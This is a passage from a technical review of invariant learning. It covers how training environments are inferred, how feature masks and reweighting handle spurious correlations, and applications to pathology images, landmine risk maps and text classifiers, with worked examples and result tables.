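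*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* illustrates the problem with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has three features: the animal, the background (water or grass) and the photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). The background counts as matching the animal when it is water for a cat or grass for a dog, and the signature when it is Irma for a cat or Eric for a dog. The training data consist of two environments, A and B, each a 90:10 mix of two purer groups.

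| | Background right | Signature right |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 90% | 90% |
| its larger part | 100% | 100% |
| its smaller part | 0% | 0% |
| Environment B | 90% | 10% |
| its larger part | 100% | 0% |
| its smaller part | 0% | 100% |

Between A and B, the signature's single-feature weight changes from 2.20 to −2.20, while the background's stays at 2.20. A variance mask would therefore drop the signature and keep the background. The background's link to the animal also reverses, but only after A and B are split into their parts.

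In the paper's example, the animal feature always matches the label, so any set of features that includes it predicts perfectly and counts as invariant, whether or not it also includes the background. The argument would work if the animal feature were sometimes wrong, like the shape detector in the cow example.

Adding environments can only shrink the collection of feature sets that look invariant. A set whose relationship to the target is the same in every possible environment also looks invariant in the training environments, but a set that looks invariant in training may not be invariant elsewhere. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* adds that a new environment removes nothing if the best invariant predictor found so far keeps its relationship to the target there. The new environment does leave that predictor in the collection, but it can still remove a smaller set. In the earlier example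 with rain in two valleys, a new correlation between the two rainfalls changed the weight on western rain when it was used alone, but not the weights when both rainfalls were used together.

### Records, dates and clusters

The simplest source of environments is a record of where the data came from. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* lists sites, experimental regimes and time periods, all of which the study design fixes in advance. But a record helps only if the environments it separates differ enough. If they don't, invariance methods may select features that are not causes, according to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026).

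Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that variation between environments matters more than the number of environments. They measure this variation by γ, the typical size of the largest shift in a spurious feature's average between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one of their models, where the target shifts the spurious features by different amounts in each environment, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(|E|γ²), where |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the examples needed per environment, as does having a quarter as many environments. The shifts also have to cover every spurious direction, since a large change in one feature gives no information about another.

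Zhou and colleagues suggest a quick check before training, which computes the range of each feature's correlation with the target across environments, then takes the median of these ranges over features. This check can miss useful variation when few features are spurious. In the online coloured-digit test, only two of the twelve features had a correlation with the label that changed across environments. The median would therefore be zero apart from noise, yet the variance mask succeeded.

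Dates can also define environments, if the periods match the changes. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly in 80% of winter photographs and 90% of summer ones. Splitting by season gives background weights of 1.39 and 2.20. Splitting by calendar year gives about 1.73 every year, so the weight looks steady.

Environments can be made by clustering the inputs, which requires no records about the data. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) clustered images of wheat fields using the outputs of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and the clusters largely matched the regions where the images were taken. Teney and colleagues used clusters of questions as environments, which also helped.

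However, clustering by appearance can hide the spurious feature. If all the grass photographs fall in one group and all the sand photographs in another, the background is constant within each group. A regression within a group then can't estimate the background's weight, and the difference between grass and sand moves into the intercept. The groups need to differ in how the background relates to the animal, which depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

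### Splitting by a biased model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the target labels to find where an ordinary model goes wrong. They train a reference model on the pooled data and freeze it. They then search for the split of the data into two environments for which this model most violates the condition that invariant risk minimization tries to enforce. They train a new model from scratch on these two environments with an existing invariant learning method.

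Let q_i(e) be the probability of assigning example i to environment e, and φ(x_i) the reference model's output. The loss in an inferred environment is

R_e = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(e) · loss(w · φ(x_i), y_i),

where N is the total number of examples. The search adjusts the probabilities to maximize the size of the derivative of R_e with respect to w at w = 1. This derivative is the one that the practical penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues squares, but here the search makes it as large as possible instead of as small as possible.

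In the cow example, the pooled model follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, so it errs exactly when the background is wrong. The search therefore puts cows on grass and camels on sand in one environment, and cows on sand and camels on grass in the other. The derivatives are −0.15 and +0.15, compared with about zero for a random split. The background is right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while shape is right 75% in both. A variance mask would therefore easily pick out the background.

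The same procedure fails when the shape detector is right 95% of the time. The pooled weight on shape is 2.94, so the model makes its errors where shape is wrong, and the search splits the photographs by whether shape is right. Shape therefore looks completely unstable across the two environments, while the background predicts the class correctly 85% of the time in both. A variance mask would drop shape and keep the background.

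Creager and colleagues prove that when the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most informative way to split the data is by whether that feature agrees with the label. They offer no such guarantee for a model that uses a mixture of features. A model trained on pooled photographs of land birds and water birds may well use a mixture, but the method still raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18%. On the coloured digits, it also did better than invariant risk minimization with the benchmark's own environments, because the environments it inferred differ more. Colour agrees with the label for 100% of examples in one inferred environment and 0% in the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the benchmark's.

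### Clusters that refine the mask

The method in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* starts without a biased model and alternates between finding environments and training a mask. It groups examples by how the target depends on the features, with one regression function per cluster. For cluster j, let h_j be the height at Y of a normal curve centred on f_j(Ψ), where Ψ denotes the features used for clustering, and let q_j be the cluster's share of the data. An example belongs to cluster j with probability

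q_j h_j / Σ_i q_i h_i.

The procedure computes these probabilities, refits the functions f_j and the shares q_j, and repeats until they settle.

Suppose two equally common clusters have the functions Ψ and −Ψ, with a noise variance of 1. An example with Ψ = 2 and Y = 1.8 belongs to the first cluster with a probability of 0.999. For an example with Ψ = 0.2 and Y = 0.3, near the point where the functions cross, the probability is only 0.53. So the clusters separate well only if many examples lie where the functions differ substantially.

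At the start, Ψ contains all the features. The method clusters the examples into environments, trains the gates m on them with the gradient-variance objective described earlier, and then clusters again using only the rejected part, (1 − m) ⊙ x. Rejecting more of the unstable features should make the clusters differ more, and clearer clusters should help the mask reject the rest. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* proves, under an assumption discussed below, that environments are at least as far apart when compared on only the unstable features as when compared on all features.

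The main simulation had ten features, one of them spurious. For 95% of the 2,000 training examples, the procedure created the spurious link by favouring points where the spurious feature was close to the part of the target determined by the stable features. The paper calls the strength of this selection r. At r = 1.9, a point where the two values differed by 1 had a 0.04 probability of being kept. The other 5% of training examples had a weak link in the opposite direction. The table shows errors over ten test environments, which include strong links in both directions.

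| Method | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Environments from a biased model's errors | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| Clustering and masking, one pass | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Invariant risk minimization with true labels | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| Clustering and masking, full loop | 0.449 | 0.465 |

The loop produced most of the improvement over pooled training. In a second simulation, where the spurious feature was an effect of the target, a single pass did worse than pooled training. Its errors ranged from 1.06 to 1.43, compared with 0.29 to 0.69 for pooled training and 0.31 to 0.32 for the full loop.

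The paper takes the small advantage over invariant risk minimization as a sign that the true environments are not always the best ones. The photographs of cats and dogs suggest this may be right, but the two methods also use different penalties, and only one selects features. Training the same mask on the true environments would have been a better comparison.

According to the paper, there is also no proof that its clustering converges. The guarantee for the whole loop shows that a good mask goes with a good division of the data and the reverse, but not that the loop finds either from its starting point. The rejected part is easy to recover with a mask on fixed inputs, but hard to recover with a network that discards information as it learns. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) therefore uses two networks, one to infer environments and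 one to learn the invariant predictor, and updates them in turn.

### Why pooled data are not enough

Without further assumptions, no method can find the invariant features from pooled data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show this in *ZIN*. In their example, which has the same percentages as the cow photographs, two explanations fit the pooled data equally well.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Pooled |
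|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1: shape right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Explanation 1: background right | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Explanation 2: shape right | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Explanation 2: background right | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under both explanations, the two cues' mistakes are unrelated within each country, so both cues are right in 63.75% of the pooled photographs. Every other combination of right and wrong cues also has the same frequency under both explanations. A method given only the pooled photographs must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. With the country labels, the background's weight varies between countries under the first explanation, and the shape's weight varies under the second.

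Lin and colleagues extend the argument to any joint distribution of features and target, counting the direct causes of the target as its invariant features. They construct a second process that starts with the spurious features as they are, draws a target from its distribution given those features, and then draws the original invariant features from their distribution given both. This process yields exactly the same joint distribution as the real data, but the spurious features are now the direct causes of the target. A method without environment labels can still succeed, but only if it assumes something more about how the data arose.

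They also tested the second explanation on digit images, making colour the invariant feature and digit shape the spurious one. Digit shape matched the label in only 10% of the test images. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | Digit shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environments from a biased model's errors | 67.2% | 17.8% |

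Inferring environments from errors works in the first column because colour is both the stronger cue and the spurious one. In the second column colour is still the stronger cue, so the method discards it, even though colour should be kept there.

The clustering method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the unstable features' relationship to the target changes greatly between environments. Suppose one predictor of the target is fitted to the unstable features and another to all the features, both in one environment, and both are tested in another. The assumption is that adding the stable features lowers the loss by at least as much in this test as it does within either environment. For example, if the background were right 90% of the time in one country and 10% in the other, adding shape would lower the log loss by 0.39 when the predictors are fitted in one country and tested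 in the other, and by 0.05 within either country, so the assumption would hold.

The original cow example does not meet this assumption. Shape lowers the loss by 0.085 within the first country, but by 0.054 for predictors fitted in the first country and tested in the second. The assumption can't be checked from pooled data alone, because the check requires knowing the environments.

When the target is continuous, clustering can separate two environments if their data fall along different lines. But if an on/off feature matches an on/off label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, an equal mix of the two looks exactly like a single environment with 85% agreement. This may help explain why the clustering method reached only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, when Lin and colleagues tried it on a simulated classification task.

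### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues' own method uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation. A function ρ divides the examples into a fixed number of environments using only Z. For a given mask, the method fits one shared classifier and a separate classifier for each environment, and minimizes

shared loss + λ · (shared loss − loss with separate classifiers).

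It chooses ρ to maximize the term in brackets and the mask to minimize the whole expression. Training can't remove this penalty by making the separate classifiers agree, because each has to fit its own environment as well as possible.

If Z records the country, the bracketed term in the cow example is 0.010 for the background alone, 0.0085 for both features, and zero for shape alone. The objective selects shape alone when λ exceeds about 24.

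The method needs two conditions. Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z may provide further information about the target. And for every spurious feature, some division based on Z must reveal that its relationship to the target changes. In terms of H, the lowest achievable loss, which for log loss is the conditional entropy,

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ,

H(Y | X_k) − H(Y | X_k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some ρ,

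where X_v contains the invariant features, X_k is any one spurious feature, and C is a positive constant.

Lin and colleagues prove that under these conditions the best mask keeps exactly the invariant features, provided λ is in a suitable range. The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough, that every feature adds information the others lack, and that adding features to a spurious one can't make its penalty vanish. The photographs of cats and dogs violate the last two assumptions, because the animal feature already predicts the label perfectly. Both conditions on Z are also necessary for this method. If the first fails, the best mask no longer keeps exactly the invariant features, and if the second fails, adding an undetected spurious feature lowers the loss without a penalty.

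The first condition rules out choosing an environment freely for each example, as Creager and colleagues do, because such a choice can depend on the label. In the cow example, shape gets a penalty of 0.562 when the photographs are split by whether shape predicts the label correctly. The background gets only 0.423 from the corresponding split. If ρ could use the labels, shape would have the larger penalty, even though it is the invariant feature.

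In a simulation with time as the auxiliary variable, one feature's link to the label stayed constant and another's changed halfway through. The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment.

| Invariant feature right | Spurious feature right, average | Pooled training | Biased model's errors | Time as Z | True periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
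| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

Inferring environments from a biased model's errors did worse than pooled training only in the first row, where the invariant feature was stronger than the spurious one. This matches the cow example, where the method fails once the shape detector is the better cue. Inferring environments from time scored within one point of using the true periods in every row.

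A test on satellite data shows how hard it can be to choose Z. The task was to identify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Accuracy was 58.3% for pooled training, 62.5% with climate as Z and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate to a failure of the first condition, since climate itself helps predict land cover. Inferring environments from a biased model's errors gave 64.8% without any auxiliary variable. This helped here, but nothing in the training data would have shown in advance that it was safe.

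Knowing which examples come from the same environment can be enough, even when nobody knows which environment that is. Suppose the cow photographs come in albums of 100, each from a single country. Under the first explanation, the background predicts the label correctly for about 80 photographs in some albums and 90 in others, while shape does so for about 75 in every album. Under the second, the accuracy of shape varies between albums while that of the background stays about the same. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) uses data of this kind, because each recorded trajectory contains many measurements from one environment. The method assigns whole trajectories to environments to minimize the prediction loss, without knowing the number of environments beforehand.

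*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) also treats extra structure as necessary, because observations alone cannot identify hidden variables and the guarantees of invariant learning depend on how the data are divided into environments. Its model estimates a probability for each possible environment and averages its predictions over them instead of using a single division. The model also keeps unstable preferences as an input, because discarding them can make recommendations worse.

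### Reweighting examples instead of dividing them

Another way to do without environments is to weight the examples so that the features become independent of one another. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, combine this weighting with a mask. They assume that the distribution of the features may change but the target's distribution given all the features does not. The *stable* features are then the smallest set that predicts the target's mean as well as all the features do.

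A spurious feature can still get a nonzero weight under this assumption if the model has the wrong form. In the braking example, distance equals the square of speed, and speed has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. Suppose tyre temperature equals the squared speed plus noise of variance 2. A linear regression on both gives temperature a weight of 0.5, because temperature helps fit the curve that a straight line in speed misses. If reweighting makes speed and temperature independent, the weight falls to zero. Removing only their linear correlation may not be enough, because temperature could still be related to the square of speed.

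The method keeps the background in the cow example because the background is informative about the animal even when shape is known, which makes it a stable feature by this definition. Reweighting the photographs to make shape and background independent leaves the background's weight at 1.73. Sandbags also count as stable, since they remain informative about the river's level when rainfall is known.

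Reweighting also wastes data. If two on/off features are each present half the time and agree in 95% of examples, making them independent requires large weights on the 5% where they disagree. A thousand examples then provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. This loss is unnecessary when both features are stable, since the predictor can safely use their correlation.

Yu and colleagues therefore let the mask decide which correlations to remove. Their reweighting step minimizes

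Σ_{i≠j} ( (1 − μ_i μ_j) · Cov_w(X_i, X_j) )²,

where Cov_w is the covariance in the reweighted data and μ_i is the current gate value of feature i. If both gates are at 0.9, the factor in front of the covariance is 0.19, so the method mostly leaves the correlation alone. If one gate is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the factor is 0.91. The next step trains clipped Gaussian gates on the reweighted examples, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, and the two steps alternate. Finally, the method refits a predictor on the features whose gates exceed a threshold.

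In a linear simulation with 1,000 examples, neither component worked well alone. The table shows root mean squared errors over the test environments.

| Method | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.572 |
| Gates without reweighting | 0.498 | 0.694 |
| Reweighting without gates | 0.586 | 0.676 |
| Both, alternating | 0.356 | 0.415 |

With 2,000 examples, the mean error of reweighting alone fell to 0.421, slightly below the 0.428 of least squares. This suggests that the main problem with reweighting had been the loss of data. The combined method's error stayed at 0.357.

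For nonlinear data, Yu and colleagues used a different reweighting method that also reduces nonlinear dependence, but they ran reweighting and selection only once because they had no way to feed the mask back into the reweighting. With 25,000 examples, the mean error was 0.126, compared with 0.176 for gates alone and 0.249 for an ordinary network. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) objects that alternating between reweighting and selection is slow, because each round must wait for the previous one, and that learning the weights requires the target.

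## How do masks fare on images, text and field data, and what do they cost?

A mask can remove the background and keep the shape only if the two are in different coordinates. The numbers in the cow example below don't come from the papers.

### When one coordinate carries both cues

Suppose the network supplies two mixtures of the cues instead of the cues themselves:

a = (shape + background) / √2

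b = (shape − background) / √2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. A linear predictor can still make the same predictions, but with different weights.

| Feature | Weight, country 1 | Weight, country 2 | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Background | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| Mixture a | 1.76 | 2.33 | 0.57 |
| Mixture b | −0.20 | −0.78 | 0.57 |

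Both mixtures now vary equally, so a variance mask doesn't favor either. A better measure of instability wouldn't help, because neither mixture works alone. A predictor that uses only a is right 80% of the time on the pooled photographs, but 42.5% of the time in a third country where the background is right only 10% of the time. With only b, the figures are 55% and 17.5%. A predictor that uses only shape would be right 75% of the time everywhere, but recovering shape takes a weight of 0.78 on both mixtures. Both gates must then be open, which lets the predictor use the background again.

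Smaller rotations do less harm, so the separation doesn't have to be perfect. If the axes turn by only 10 degrees, the weight on the coordinate that mostly measures shape changes by 0.14, and the weight on the other changes by 0.80. A mask can be based on that difference, and a linear predictor that keeps only the first coordinate is still right 75% of the time in every country.

Ordinary training doesn't favour one set of axes over another if the next layer is linear, because that layer can undo any rotation. Weight decay doesn't either, since a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

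Invariant risk minimization doesn't have this problem. Its practical penalty depends only on the predictions, and a linear model can make the same predictions from either pair of features. In the cow example, it can therefore find the weights that recover shape, which are both 0.78. Because masks and invariance penalties differ in this way, success with one is weak evidence about the other.

### An early mask on a network's activations

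In 2021, Alesiani and colleagues applied their gates to the activations of an image network, in a method called the Gated Information Bottleneck. It penalizes the entropy of the gated activations, which is roughly the amount of information they carry, so the gates tend to shut off activations the classifier doesn't need. The method doesn't measure weight variance.

The experiment used coloured images of digits, clothes, Japanese characters and letters, each sorted into two classes. The network was trained on two environments, one after the other. Colour matched the label for 60% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. As in the earlier coloured-digit experiment, a classifier that ignored colour could reach at most 75% accuracy.

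Pooled training scored between 21.1% and 24.4% on the four test sets. Invariant risk minimization did the same, give or take half a point, because it was never trained on the two environments together. The mask scored 55.1% on digits and clothes, 49.3% on letters and 47.5% on Japanese characters. It clearly reduced reliance on colour, but random guessing would score about 50% on a two-class task, so there is little sign that the network learned to use shape instead. On clothes, the network's accuracy in the training environments was 79.9%, above the 75% that shape alone allows, so it probably still used some colour.

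Javed and colleagues' random search came closer to 75% on similar images, but it changed the network as well as the mask and compared two known environments.

### Masking a pathology model

One way to look for better axes before masking is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector into a longer vector with mostly zero entries. It is trained to rebuild the original vector from those entries. Ideally, each entry of the longer vector responds to one recognizable thing.

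In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used this approach on images of prostate tissue. The task was to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years of surgery. A pretrained pathology network turned each patch of tissue into 768 numbers, which the autoencoder expanded to 3,840 features. Witte and colleagues then averaged each feature over all patches in a tissue sample.

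To find features that depend on how the image was made, they used 8,141 tissue samples that appear in two sets of scans, ScanA and ScanB. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and ranked the features by their weights. They then set the top k features to zero and trained a second linear classifier on ScanA alone to predict relapse.

This criterion measures whether a feature reveals the environment, whereas weight variance measures whether the feature's link to the target changes. It would fail in the cow example, where half the photographs in each country show grass. The background doesn't help a linear classifier tell the countries apart, so the mask would keep it. The criterion can also remove a good feature, for example if one hospital treats more advanced cancers. That can't happen between ScanA and ScanB, because both contain the same tissue. Paired scans therefore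 suit this method much better than data from two separate hospitals would.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent. This is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who relapsed than to one who didn't, so random guessing scores 50. The last four sets differ from ScanA in how the tissue was prepared or digitized, and neither the autoencoder nor the classifiers were trained on them.

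| Test set | No autoencoder | Autoencoder, no mask | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA and ScanB, mean | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| ScanA.spot | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| ScanA.thin | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| ScanA.thick | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| ScanA.long | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Four unseen sets, mean | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

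On ScanA and ScanB, masking 256 features worked best. Accounting for the total gain of 1.18 points, the mask added only 0.25 and the autoencoder added the rest. On the unseen sets, the best mask removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. It raised the mean by 0.75 points over the model without an autoencoder, and by 1.29 over the unmasked autoencoder.

The method failed on ScanA.thin, where the masked model stayed 1.85 points below the model without an autoencoder. The drop came from the autoencoder, which lowered performance by 2.70 points on its own, and the mask recovered only 0.85. Witte and colleagues suggest that some shifts involve factors that their comparison of two scans doesn't capture.

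The larger problem is choosing k. Someone with only ScanA and ScanB would have chosen 256, and with that mask, scores on the unseen sets were slightly lower than with no autoencoder (61.03 against 61.42). The gain of 0.75 points depends on knowing that a much larger mask works better elsewhere.

It is also unclear what the larger mask removes. Witte and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly they point to ScanB, which they found worked more consistently than the alternatives. The mask keeps the 340 features with the lowest weights, including those that point most strongly to ScanA, which also reveal the scanner. All four unseen sets appear from their names to be variants of ScanA, so part of the gain may come from keeping features that suit ScanA rather than from removing information about the scanner.

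A control experiment by Witte and colleagues supports the method. They measured whether samples with similar features tend to share an outcome or a scanner. Masking features by rank consistently shifted the balance towards the outcome, while masking the same number at random changed little until about 1,000 features were masked. Running the same control on the relapse predictions would be even more informative.

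### Features that do not recur

Sparse autoencoders don't always learn the same feature directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on the activations of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random starting point between runs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

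In autoencoders that keep only the 64 largest entries, 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these rarely recurring features, but it levelled off at around 8%. Witte and colleagues used an older design with an L1 penalty, in which only 0.3% to 0.6% of the features almost never recurred. But that design reproduced the original activations less accurately, capturing 83% to 86% of their variance instead of 89%.

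As a group, the features that don't recur occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Each run divides that region along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time.

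This is the rotation problem again. If shape and background lay in such a plane, one run might produce axes that separate them and another might produce axes that each mix the two. The same masking procedure would then succeed in the first run and fail in the second. Even when the predictions hardly change between runs, a list of masked features from one run can't be reused in the next.

This is probably a minor concern for the pathology model. Its autoencoder is of the more repeatable type, and the scores with 3,500 features masked had standard deviations of at most 0.17 points over five random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that features that don't recur contribute little to GPT-2's predictions, although they studied text rather than tissue.

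### A mask in the field

*RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) avoids the rotation problem because its inputs are named measurements, such as altitude, rainfall and distance to the nearest road. The system is meant to help demining teams in Colombia decide where to search first. It divides the land into 500-by-500-metre cells and uses 70 features to estimate the risk of mines in each. In the main study region, Antioquia, only 1.6% of the cells contained mines.

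The best single predictor is the record of past mine incidents nearby, but a model that relies on it raises false alarms around old incidents and misses mines in places with no records. RELand therefore combines invariant risk minimization with a mask that is the same for every cell. To compute this mask, RELand uses a function called sparsemax to turn the network's scores for each cell into shares that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero, and then averages these shares over the training set.

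In the table, the Antioquia figures come from holding out one municipality at a time, and the Bolívar figures from training on Antioquia and testing on a distant region. "False alarms" is the average number of mine-free cells that a model ranks above a mined cell. TabNet is an existing network that chooses a separate mask for each example.

| Model | Antioquia, ROC area | Antioquia, false alarms | Bolívar, ROC area | Bolívar, false alarms |
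|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, pooled training | 89.25 | 198 | 87.78 | 722 |
| Plain network, invariant risk minimization | 94.15 | 107 | 91.79 | 292 |
| TabNet | 92.27 | 133 | 93.90 | 237 |
| RELand | 92.90 | 132 | 93.71 | 247 |

The invariance penalty improved the plain network in both regions and cut the standard deviation of the ROC area across Antioquia's municipalities from 11.84 to 3.40. The mask's effect is less clear. Within Antioquia, RELand did worse than the plain network with the same penalty, which Dulce Rubio and colleagues describe as a trade-off for a model that people can interpret. RELand did better than that network in Bolívar, but so did TabNet, which has no invariance penalty. RELand also differs from the plain network in more than its mask, and the Bolívar data cover only five municipalities.

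The environments came from the labels. A cell counted as "easy" if past incidents nearby correctly indicated whether it held mines, and as "hard" if they didn't. Past incidents therefore always predict the label correctly in one environment and incorrectly in the other, like the background in the split that Creager and colleagues' method finds for the cow photographs. Dulce Rubio and colleagues had good reasons to suspect this feature, but the same procedure would make any feature they chose look unstable.

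Even so, replacing pooled training with invariant risk minimization raised the importance of the number of past incidents within 500 metres from 5.49 to 11.28 on a scale of 100. The importance of the number within two kilometres fell from 6.91 to 0.81. The model seems to have dropped overlapping versions of the history and kept the most local one, the feature that defined the two environments. A mask guided by weight variance would have closed that feature's gate first. It is doubtful that this would have helped, since past incidents remain a strong predictor in both regions.

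### Text, without a mask

The clearest recent results for invariance training come from a model with no input mask. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produces for each text. They planted misleading clues in the texts through the label, a hidden common cause, or selection of the examples. In training, each clue's link to the label was stronger in one environment than in the other. Clues from the label or from selection, for example, agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, they reversed the link completely.

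When the test reversed the clue, invariant risk minimization was more accurate than pooled training in all nine combinations of clue and data set, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the clue worked as in training, it was less accurate than pooled training by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The table gives accuracy for three of the nine combinations.

| Task and source of the clue | Pooled, as in training | Invariant, as in training | Pooled, reversed | Invariant, reversed |
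|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| News topic, hidden common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film genre, hidden common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Nothing suggests that the clues occupied separate coordinates among the 768, and the method didn't require this. A mask on the same coordinates might have done much worse.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring link, between gender and profession in short biographies. They formed ten pairs of professions, each with one typical of men and one typical of women, such as physician and nurse. By resampling, they made gender match the typical pattern in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Average test accuracy rose from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where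 the text contains fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy reached only 47.1%, up from 8.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

A third experiment shows the drawback of masking more directly. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that, in the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones.

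| Test reviews | Pooled training | Invariant, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With the strong penalty, the names had almost no effect on the classifier, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points on reviews without names. These figures imply that if every review contained a name, the invariant classifier would be more accurate only if the name was misleading in more than about 60% of them. A penalty a tenth as strong did slightly better than pooled training over the whole test (74.5% against 73.9%), but left the classifier much more sensitive to the names.

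The reversed tests are therefore the best case for invariance methods. They show what happens if a link reverses, but not how often this occurs.

### What a closed gate gives up

Gu and colleagues (2025) use photographs of cows and camels to illustrate how removing spurious features can discard useful information. The background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs in one training environment and 70% in another. Because the match rate varies, an invariant predictor drops the background, even though it would still be informative in any new environment where it matches more than half the time.

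How much of that benefit a predictor gets depends on the weight it gives the background. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, as before, and its errors are independent of the background's. Pooled training on the two environments gives the background a weight of 1.55. The table compares the log loss (lower is better) at this weight with the loss under a closed gate and at a weight of 0.41, which would be ideal if the background matched 60% of the time.

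| Weight on background | Match 95% | Match 70% | Match 60% | Match 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gate closed) | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.41 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.700 |
| 1.55 (pooled) | 0.235 | 0.538 | 0.660 | 1.266 |

The pooled predictor beats the closed gate only when the match exceeds 68%, because it gives the background too much weight for environments where the match is weaker. With a background weight of 0.41, the threshold falls to 55%, and it approaches 50% as the weight shrinks towards zero. So the background helps whenever it matches more than half the time, but only if the predictor relies on it lightly. The tunable penalty in the same paper can produce intermediate weights like these.

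The best choice also depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose new environments usually resemble the two in training, in equal shares, but sometimes have a match of only 10%. If this happens in more than about 20% of new environments, the closed gate has a lower average loss than the pooled predictor. Above about 38%, it also has a lower average loss than the small weight. This probability can't be estimated from the two training environments, so it has to come from knowledge of the subject.

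Avoiding the worst outcome can still justify a considerable loss of average accuracy when some errors do much more harm than others. A missed landmine can kill someone, while a false alarm wastes a search, and a model that relies on past incidents tends to miss mines in places where nobody has recorded an incident.

### The case for keeping unstable features

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which the unstable feature is a real cause:

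y = x₁ + c · x₂ + noise,

where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. Words that carry different connotations in different communities behave somewhat like x₂. Invariant risk minimization keeps only x₁. If the noise has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 4, dropping x₂ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 5.

Their remedy is to divide the environments into groups with the same c and look for invariant features within each group. A predictor for the right group can then use x₂ and still reject effects of the target. But using x₂ with the wrong sign gives an error of 17, so on average this method beats dropping x₂ only if it chooses the wrong group less than a quarter of the time. The number of ways to divide the environments also grows exponentially, so the method needs outside information such as dates or communities. Choraria and colleagues note that pooled training would probably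 beat both approaches in a simplified setting where all the available features are causes.

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) make a more general case in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*. They train models to outline organs and other structures in three-dimensional medical scans. A frozen network supplies features that change little between scanners, while the raw image intensities are informative but vary. A model trained on the stable features alone did no better than one trained on raw images with heavy augmentation (artificial distortion of the training images).

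They therefore feed both to one model and hide randomly chosen channels at each training step. Unlike learned gates, these random masks last for only one step, and they are meant to keep the model from ignoring the stable features, not to remove the unstable ones.

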